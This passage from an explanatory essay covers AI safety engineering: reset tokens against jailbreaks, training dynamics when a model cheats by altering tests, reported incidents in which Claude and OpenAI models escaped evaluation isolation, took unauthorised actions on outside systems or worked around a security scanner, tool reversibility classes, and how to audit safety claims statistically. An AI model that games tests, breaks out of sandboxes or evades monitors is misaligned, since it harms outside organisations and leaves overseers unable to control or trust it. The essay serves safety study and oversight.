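| Llama-3-8B, no resets | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B, with resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

The benefit is much larger under sampling, which is how most chatbots run. If each sample from the last model failed independently with probability 0.028, about 25% of prompts would produce an unsafe answer within ten samples. The actual figure was 16%, so the failures are concentrated on particular prompts. Llama Guard 2 filtered the training data, chose the fragments and judged the results, so the figures partly measure agreement with that classifier.

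Supervised training alone hardly helped, because the models almost never used the reset token. After DPO, the Llama model reset on 49.9% of these prompts, although the version without resets had answered only 5.2% of them unsafely. So at least about nine in ten resets came on prompts that the version without resets would have answered safely. A safety system that intervened this often would be intolerable in a car, but here the false alarms added about a second before the first useful word and reduced throughput by 12%. On ordinary questions, the model virtually never reset.

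Backtracking also made deliberate attacks harder. One attack searched for a string of text that would both draw out a harmful answer and suppress the reset token. It succeeded on 73% of prompts against Llama without resets and 21% with them. AutoDAN, which automatically rewrites known jailbreak prompts, still succeeded 37% of the time, down from 84%. Zhang and colleagues say all the models they tested remain far from adequately robust.

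The method works only if the software holds back the reply until it is complete, and a reset can't recall an email an agent has already sent.

### What the weight update keeps

Once training has scored a text sample and updated the model's weights, deleting the text doesn't undo the update.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a programming task. Two solve it, two cheat by altering the tests, and six fail. A checker that looks only at whether the tests pass gives the cheats the same reward as the solutions. Using GRPO's formula from earlier, the advantages depend on what the developer does about the cheats:

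| Treatment of the cheats | Advantage of a solution | Advantage of a cheat | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward them like solutions | 1.22 | 1.22 | −0.82 |
| Drop them before computing advantages | 1.73 | No direct update | −0.58 |
| Score them as failures | 2.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The model produced the same two unsafe samples in every row, so a limit on the number of unsafe samples would apply equally to all three, even though training encourages cheating in the first row and discourages it in the third. For text that nobody reads and nothing executes, limiting what training reinforces matters far more than limiting the number of unsafe samples.

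It also depends on detecting the bad samples. If the developer catches only one of the two cheats and scores it as a failure, the group's mean reward falls to 0.3 and the other cheat's advantage rises to 1.53, higher than if the developer had caught neither. Partial detection can therefore reinforce whatever the detector misses more strongly than no detection would.

Another worry is that a model rewarded for cheating on programming tasks will behave worse elsewhere. Training can affect behavior outside the setting where it took place. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) cites earlier studies of chat models in which a few adversarial examples undid a model's safety training, and even harmless training data sometimes weakened it.

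Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, found a different side effect. Some public tool-use datasets contain standard replies in which the assistant declines to act. Training a small model on data containing these replies cut its accuracy on part of a general function-calling test from 88.0% to 31.4%, while its results in the training domain looked perfect. Filtering out the replies restored accuracy to 84.8%. Declining isn't misbehaviour, but the example shows that a developer who tests only in the training domain can miss a large change.

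Plaut's own experiments suggest that such changes aren't inevitable. They used ToolEmu, a set of 144 agent tasks in which one language model plays the tools and another scores the agent's safety and helpfulness. Plaut first trained four models for safety, then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training alone) / (safety after safety training alone − safety after helpfulness training alone).

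Plaut found a persistence of 84%. For example, if the two kinds of training gave safety scores of 2 and 1 on their own, the score after both would be 1.84. But the second round of training rewarded helpful runs, not runs chosen for being harmful, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer accidentally rewarded cheating.

An agent can also retain a bad lesson without any change to its weights. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had language models with frozen weights play small grid games and write rules for themselves after each round. Some received a warning whenever an action was dangerous, and others saw only their game score. In a boat-racing game, Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved safely under a fixed prompt, with a hidden safety score of 20. When it revised its rules using only the game score, its median safety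 score fell to −10.

Gallego calls this reward hacking, but the visible game score also fell, from 10 to −5, so the model's behavior looks more like a mistaken inference from experience than a successful exploit. Each condition had only three repetitions, and Gemini 3 Flash's results in this game varied widely. Still, a developer who inspects only the weights would miss anything the agent wrote in its notes.

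With warnings, the agents usually found safe behaviour within one or two rounds. But a warning arrived only after the agent had done something dangerous. That does no harm in a grid game, whereas on a company's live database every warning would mean a real mistake.

### When the trial reaches real systems

Once a model can use tools, a trial can do harm before anyone scores it, so the classical problem of safe exploration applies again. In 2026 several AI developers found that models under test had affected systems outside the test.

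Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including ones from reinforcement learning, and found no other case as severe.

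Another incident occurred during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access and that it took unauthorised actions online.

The Japanese news article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke out of isolation during a cybersecurity evaluation in July and entered systems belonging to another company, Hugging Face. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

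| Incident | Evaluation or training? | Was internet access intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Four incidents with Claude models | Evaluation | No |
| UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 | Evaluation | Yes |
| OpenAI, July | Evaluation | No |
| OpenAI, 20 September | Training | No |

Only the last was exploration in the strict sense, because the model was not learning from its attempts in the others. The distinction affects what a developer has to repair. An evaluation leaves the model unchanged, although the model's actions may have changed outside systems. In training, a grader might have marked answers reached by the forbidden route as correct, and the next update would then have made that route more likely.

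The evaluations also show that a model's judgement of its surroundings can be unreliable. Claude Mythos 5 kept describing the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed the same tool outputs, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its actions. An agent that treats the real world as a simulation may take risks that would be acceptable only in a simulation.

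Anthropic also replayed the transcript with an added reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic could restart the transcript freely because it was text and another model simulated the tools, but nobody could restart the affected systems that way.

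Anthropic looked for a cause in its training data and found the same biased reasoning in some reinforcement learning transcripts. The rate didn't rise as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks weren't directly rewarding it, and Anthropic didn't find a single root cause. Adding more tasks designed to teach good behaviour reduced the biased reasoning on a separate test, which is some evidence that lessons from training carry over to new situations.

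### Where an agent can practise

A sandbox, an isolated computing environment, is the nearest equivalent to deleting text. If the agent damages files inside it, the developer can restore a saved copy. This works only if the isolation holds. Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as planned. In OpenAI's cases, the models found ways around the barriers.

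OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes moving the training and evaluation of its most advanced models to offline environments and using its strongest models to test the barriers. It notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training. Isolation therefore has to be strongest when the developer has the least reason to trust the model.

A developer also needs a way to stop a trial. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the September incident within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for about two and a half hours. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that now halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. This is much faster, but an agent making one tool call per second could still make 35 more calls,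 and stopping it doesn't reverse anything it has already done.

Simulated tools let the agent practise actions that would be unacceptable even once, such as sending a payment to the wrong person. ToolEmu's tasks include changing a patient's medication and dispatching firefighters, and another language model makes up the results. No patient is at risk, but the agent learns how the simulator responds, and a hospital's software may respond differently. Plaut's models also learned from recorded runs, without any live exploration during training, but recordings don't include the results of actions that nobody tried.

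Offline training therefore postpones some exploration. An agent that has practised only on a copy of the web will meet unfamiliar websites after training, when its mistakes have real consequences. Staged access limits the damage by widening permissions gradually. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's development into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring in the research stage and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During internal deployment, employees use the model for real work, with access to company systems, before the public gets it.

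Each new stage is still a trial with real consequences, but it exposes fewer people. A developer could limit the risk further by letting the agent only read at first, then write to test accounts, and only later act on real ones. Even reading on the open web carries some risk, since a search query can reveal private information to whoever runs the website.

### Which actions can an agent undo?

Staged access works better if the developer knows which actions are reversible. Moldovan and Abbeel asked whether a robot could return to its starting state. For an agent, someone similarly has to determine whether each tool's effects can be undone.

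Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes in *Can You Undo It?* and use them to assign draft labels to 536 tools that agents can call.

| Class | What it covers | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Calls that only read | 333 |
| R1 | Changes that the agent can reverse exactly | 31 |
| R2 | Changes that it can reverse apart from a small, acceptable difference | 18 |
| R3 | By default, destructive changes inside a closed system | 39 |
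| R4 | Sending content to outsiders, and any call the software doesn't recognise | 115 |

A change can be exactly reversed only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent responsible can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. A backup provides the record, but restoring it can't remove what someone learned from reading an email.

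Returning to the starting state, which Moldovan and Abbeel's robot needed to do, can be harmful when others share the environment. If an agent edits a shared file and a colleague then adds a paragraph, restoring the original file deletes the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi found that merging the versions worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to resolve overlapping edits.

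Deciding a tool's class is also hard. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of the draft labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions. The reviewed labels matched the draft for only 75 tools and were in a higher class for 67. Many tools also carry simpler labels from their makers, such as "read-only" or "destructive". Converting these to the five classes gave a different result from the draft for 118 of 481 tools.

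The classes can tell software when to ask a person for approval. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see which actions different rules would have stopped:

| Rule | Attack actions stopped, out of 29 | Approvals requested in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask before any change | 18 | 1,895 |
| Five classes, with a check on what the agent has read | 29 | 1,904 |

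All 11 extra cases came from treating a web visit as a possible leak once the agent had read some data. The improvement therefore came from considering the order of actions, and the replay gives little evidence that five classes work better than two. The classes also did not reduce the number of interruptions.

A user might tolerate about 1.6 approval requests per run, but training on a million episodes would produce about 1.6 million requests. During training, it makes more sense to send every R2, R3 or R4 action to a simulated tool and keep human approval for deployment.

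Another option is to train the agent to recognise risky actions itself. Kovalenko and Redchych built a simulated office in which every tool has one of four effects, each with a rule:

| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Don't call it if the answer is already known |
| Read | List emails | Don't repeat it unless something has changed |
| Write | Move a calendar event | Read the current state first |
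| Destructive | Send an email or place an order | Propose it and wait for the user to confirm |

Sending an email counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. Software can check the rules by replaying the agent's calls, without another model's judgement. Before training, Qwen3-4B made 94 deletions or sends without confirmation on the main test. Training on correct examples raised its rate of completed tasks from 53% to 99% on that test, and from 74% to 83% in an online shop with tools it had never seen.

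Training on examples of forbidden actions added nothing to this. If that holds more widely, an agent can learn to avoid many dangerous actions from correct demonstrations, without first trying them. But the habit of asking for confirmation transferred only partly to the shop. The models had tied it to particular tool names, and adding the effect labels to the tool descriptions helped only a little. A developer who connects a new tool should therefore have software outside the model enforce the confirmation.

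Checking actions one at a time can also miss harm that builds up over a sequence. OpenAI describes a long-running model that worked around a security scanner in steps that each looked acceptable but led to a result nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. A shopping agent could similarly empty an account through a series of small orders, each below the amount that needs approval. To prevent this, the software has to keep a running total, which is the kind of accounting InferenceGuard's budget provides.

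## Testing the result: judges, baselines and sample sizes

After choosing a cost, a limit and a monitor, a developer still needs to test whether the finished system does less harm than a simpler one would. Published results often don't settle this, because the system was built to improve the same score used to evaluate it, or because it was compared only with other steering methods.

### What was proved and what was measured

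Most theorems about these methods concern a learned score. The proof for HC-RLHF, the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, bounds the average output of the method's own cost model. The theorem still holds if that model gives a dangerous answer a low score. The researchers also note that the guarantee can weaken if people rephrase requests to evade detection.

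The evidence about harm itself comes from a separate judge, GPT-4, and is much weaker. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 found HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's 46 times and more harmful 29 times, with 25 ties. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear about 6% of the time. On another 83 prompts, about subjects such as crime and privacy, GPT-4 preferred HC-RLHF 23 times and Safe RLHF 14 times, and a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 19% of the time. Both results weakly favour HC-RLHF. A win rate doesn't measure how often a model does harm, since the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful.

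### When one classifier does every job

Karnik and Bansal used the same tweet classifier to train BRT-Align, check its warnings and score its steered text. Ji and colleagues likewise used the same cost model to train InferenceGuard's critic, guide its search and evaluate its answers.

Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 answers are harmful and the classifier detects 80 of them. If a filter removes every answer the classifier flags, and the same classifier then measures the harm rate, the result will be 0%, although at least 20 harmful answers remain. There may be more, because steering can turn some of the 80 into harmful answers that the classifier doesn't detect. This circular test shows that the controller can optimise its score, but not how much harm is left.

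Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers makes the problem worse. Suppose 1% of answers are harmful but get the highest possible score because of a flaw in the classifier. A single sample is one of these answers 1% of the time, the highest-scoring of 20 samples is one 18% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 100 samples is one 63% of the time. The average classifier score would rise with each increase in the number of samples.

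The judge should therefore not have been used in training or steering. Using a different network helps, but it may make the same mistakes as the one used there if both were trained on similar labels. People should also label a random sample of the answers, including some that the judge passed, because only those can show what it misses.

### Comparing with methods that ignore the steps

Two simple methods treat an answer as a single action. Best-of-N sampling generates N complete answers and returns the one with the best score. Regeneration checks a finished answer and generates a new one if the answer fails. Both can use the same classifier as a stepwise method, so comparing them with that method measures the effect of working step by step.

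Karnik and Bansal include neither. BRT-Align made 67% of gpt-oss-20b's offensive answers safe. If a fresh sample succeeded 40% of the time, as the rival steering methods did, three independent attempts would produce at least one safe answer in 78% of cases. Attempts at the same prompt aren't independent, so the true figure could be lower, but the calculation shows why a resampling baseline matters.

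*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026) compares whole-answer and token-level methods directly. Its method, LARA, finds a weight λ for harm and scores answers by r − λc, where r is the reward and c is the measure of harm.

Finding the right price might seem to require training a new policy for each candidate λ. The KL-regularised optimum derived earlier avoids this. At a fixed λ, the best policy is the original model with each answer reweighted by exp((r − λc)/β), and the value of the objective is β log Z. For a cost limit τ, the problem then reduces to finding the λ ≥ 0 that minimises

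g(λ) = β E_x[log E_y exp((r − λc)/β)] + λτ,

where x ranges over prompts and y over the original model's answers. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost of the reweighted policy. This slope never falls as λ rises, because its own rate of change is the variance of the cost divided by β. A binary search can therefore find the price at which the average cost equals the limit. The researchers used 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each, repeated the search on 10,000 resampled versions of the data in about two minutes, and took a deliberately high estimate of λ.

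The price is exact for the reweighted distribution over whole answers. The paper extends this to best-of-N, but best-of-N only approximates that distribution. Take the earlier example of a detailed answer with reward 10 and cost 5, and a refusal with reward 2 and cost −5. If the original model gives each half the time, λ = 0.8 keeps the mixture equal and the average cost at zero. Best-of-N, however, picks the detailed answer whenever it is available at λ = 0.79, and the refusal whenever it is available at λ = 0.81. With thousands of prompts and varied answers, such jumps should largely average out. The results for the best of 20 answers from Llama-3.2-3B suggest that they did:

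| Limit on average cost | Price λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | None works | – |

Choosing for helpfulness alone already gave an average of −3.5, and selection can only pick from answers the model wrote, so the penalty could lower the average by only about one point.

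For token-level methods, using the same penalty weight λ is only a heuristic. The exact next-token rule requires averaging exp((r − λc)/β) over every possible continuation, and practical methods replace that average with a score for the prefix.

On 1,024 test prompts, choosing the best of 20 answers gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that don't change the model's weights. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better. Three token-level methods reduced harm but were less helpful than the starting model. Two of them scored prefixes in doubtful ways. ARGS applied a reward model meant for complete answers, and PARGS relied on the assumption that every prefix should have the same preference label as its full answer. CD-Q, which learned to predict the final score from a prefix, performed best of the three. The result is therefore stronger evidence against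 those particular scores than against stepwise control in general.

The choice of judge also mattered. The main judges were published reward and cost models, separate from the ones used to select answers. When GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers, raising λ from 0 to 2 hardly changed best-of-20's ratings. The researchers attribute this to GPT-4o-mini treating helpfulness and harmlessness as one quality, since its ratings for the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the published models. That is plausible, but ratings would also stay flat if the cost model were rewarding differences that don't matter to anyone else. Human labels on a few hundred answers would help decide between these explanations.

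An older detoxification experiment on GPT-2 also seems to favour rewriting the whole text, though less clearly than its main figures suggest. In *Unified Detoxifying and Debiasing in Language Generation via Inference-time Adaptive Optimization*, Yang, Yi and colleagues (2022) adjusted a few of the model's parameters during generation. One version corrected a token only when a classifier flagged it. Another steered every token, then rewrote the whole text with gentler steering if it wasn't fluent enough.

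| Method | Prompts with a toxic text | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flagged tokens | 14.3% | 37.57 |
| Steer every token, no rewriting | 4.0% | 47.08 |
| Steer every token, rewrite if not fluent | 4.3% | 22.40 |

Rewriting made the text more fluent, but constant steering reduced its toxicity. Each rewrite was also steered token by token, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of starting again.

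Best-of-N did worse than InferenceGuard when Ji and colleagues gave both the same budget rule. With Alpaca-7B, the best of 500 answers stayed within budget for 65.74% of prompts, while InferenceGuard managed 91.04% in about half the time. However, the budget adds up costs over prefixes, which suits a method that tracks the running total. A judge who read only the finished answers might find a smaller gap.

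Theorists also disagree about best-of-N. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) note that earlier analyses, which measured expected true reward, called it statistically suboptimal and open to exploiting flaws in the reward model. Sriraman and Block instead use win rate and prove that the earlier approaches are suboptimal by that measure. An auditor should therefore choose the measure before comparing methods.

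### What would count in favour of stepwise control

The clearest evidence for a stepwise method would be an independent judge finding less harm for the same amount of computing. Even a tie on harm could favour the stepwise method if it saves time. A monitor that rejects a 500-token answer at token 20 wastes 20 tokens instead of the 500 wasted by a check at the end. The time saved has to be measured against regeneration, though. BRT-Align took 0.9 seconds per answer on Llama2-7b, while two rival steering methods took 1.7 and 5.8, but we can't tell from these times whether regenerating would have been slower. Best-of-N can also generate its answers in parallel, so it may use much more computing without making the user wait much longer.

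Streaming is a stronger reason to use stepwise control. Whole-answer methods can't show anything until the text is complete, while a stepwise filter can let the user start reading almost at once. A fair test of a streaming filter has to count everything the user saw, including any words the filter later withdrew. Stepwise control also has a clear advantage when an agent acts on real systems, because choosing the best of 20 runs afterward doesn't undo the emails the other runs sent.

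### Testing under the conditions of use

Sampling settings can change the result even with the same model and prompts. LARA's tests sampled at temperature 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more common than usual and so gives more varied candidates. At a lower temperature, the 20 answers would be more alike, and best-of-N would have less variety to choose from.

Results can also vary with response length. Yang and colleagues measured how differently GPT-2 wrote about men and women at several maximum lengths. Their method reduced the gap by 8% at a maximum of 20 tokens, 43% at 30, 11% at 40 and 38% at 50. The irregular pattern suggests a lot of noise, and a study that tested only one of these lengths could have reported a reduction as small as 8% or as large as 43%. They also cite work by others showing that changing the temperature can reverse the direction of a measured bias.

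The number of texts sampled per prompt can also change the reported rate. With the same settings, Yang and colleagues found at least one toxic text for 4.3% of prompts when they sampled five texts per prompt, and for 18.9% when they sampled 25 per prompt on a larger set of prompts. The extra samples alone could explain the increase, because if every text has the same independent chance of being toxic, a rate of 4.3% with five texts implies about 20% with 25.

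Test reports should give the violation rate for each prompt as well as the mean. Suppose one model gives a harmful answer 1% of the time on every prompt, and another always does so on 1% of prompts and never on the rest. Both have a mean violation rate of 1%. With ten answers per prompt, the first model fails at least once on 9.6% of prompts and the second on 1%. Regenerating answers that a good classifier flags would remove nearly all of the first model's harmful answers but none of the second's. The second model needs new training or a fixed refusal on those prompts.

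### How many answers to test

If a model gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

This gives the earlier bound of about 0.1% for 3,000 trials, so a model could pass every trial and still give a million harmful answers in a billion. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

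| Harmful answers in 3,000 | 95% upper bound | Harmful answers per billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 1.0 million |
| 1 | 0.16% | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2.6 million |
| 10 | 0.56% | 5.6 million |

These bounds assume independent trials. Ten answers to each of 300 prompts make 3,000 answers, but if failures depend mainly on the prompt, the test has only 300 independent trials and the bound is 1%. The bound also rises if the judge misses harmful answers. If it catches 80% of them, finding none in 3,000 independent answers allows a true rate of up to 0.125%.

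Repeated testing can also produce a clean result by luck. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 prompts without a failure. If a developer tests five versions with that failure rate on separate samples, there is a 90% chance that at least one will pass. The developer should choose a version first and then test it on fresh prompts.

Comparing two systems takes more data than many papers use. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in harmful answers from 1% to 0.5%, a developer needs about 4,700 answers from each system. A random sample of ordinary prompts can't establish a limit on what a determined attacker can find, so developers need to test attacks separately.

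### An audit of an invented claim

Suppose a company sells StepGuard, a token-by-token filter for health chatbots, and claims that it is "provably safe" and has cut harmful answers from 8% to zero. The product and figures here are invented.

The company's report contains a theorem that bounds a classifier's average score if the value function is exact. The same classifier trained the value function, steered the text and judged the result. The test used 200 prompts with ten answers each, at a low temperature and a 100-token limit. The real service samples at a higher temperature, allows 600 tokens and shows text as the model writes it. The only baseline was the unfiltered model.

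The theorem therefore doesn't concern harm to patients, and the zero means only that the classifier flagged no failures in outputs it had helped produce. Even if the classifier were perfect, 200 independent prompts without a failure would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 1.5% on the failure rate.

An auditor draws 3,000 new prompts from the service's traffic and runs three systems under the real settings, with one answer per prompt. Clinicians who don't know which system wrote an answer read everything a user would have seen.

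| System | Harmful answers | Rate and 95% interval | Wait for first words | Time for full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 240 | 8.0% (7.1–9.0%) | 0.5 s | 6.0 s |
| StepGuard | 30 | 1.0% (0.7–1.4%) | 0.7 s | 8.0 s |
| Regenerate if the classifier objects | 33 | 1.1% (0.8–1.5%) | 6.6 s | 6.6 s |

StepGuard works, but the test gives no reason to think it prevents more harm than regeneration. Its advantage is that users can start reading about six seconds sooner. At a million answers a day, about 10,000 would still be harmful.

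The auditor then samples ten StepGuard answers for each of 300 prompts and finds 30 harmful answers, all from six prompts about combining medicines. If every answer had been equally likely to be harmful, about 29 prompts would have produced at least one harmful answer. The company could therefore remove much of the remaining harm by sending questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist.

An accurate version of the claim would be: "On 3,000 prompts from the service, clinicians judged 1.0% of answers harmful with StepGuard and 8.0% without it. Regenerating flagged answers did about as well but made users wait six seconds longer for the first words. We have no guarantee that any individual answer is harmless."
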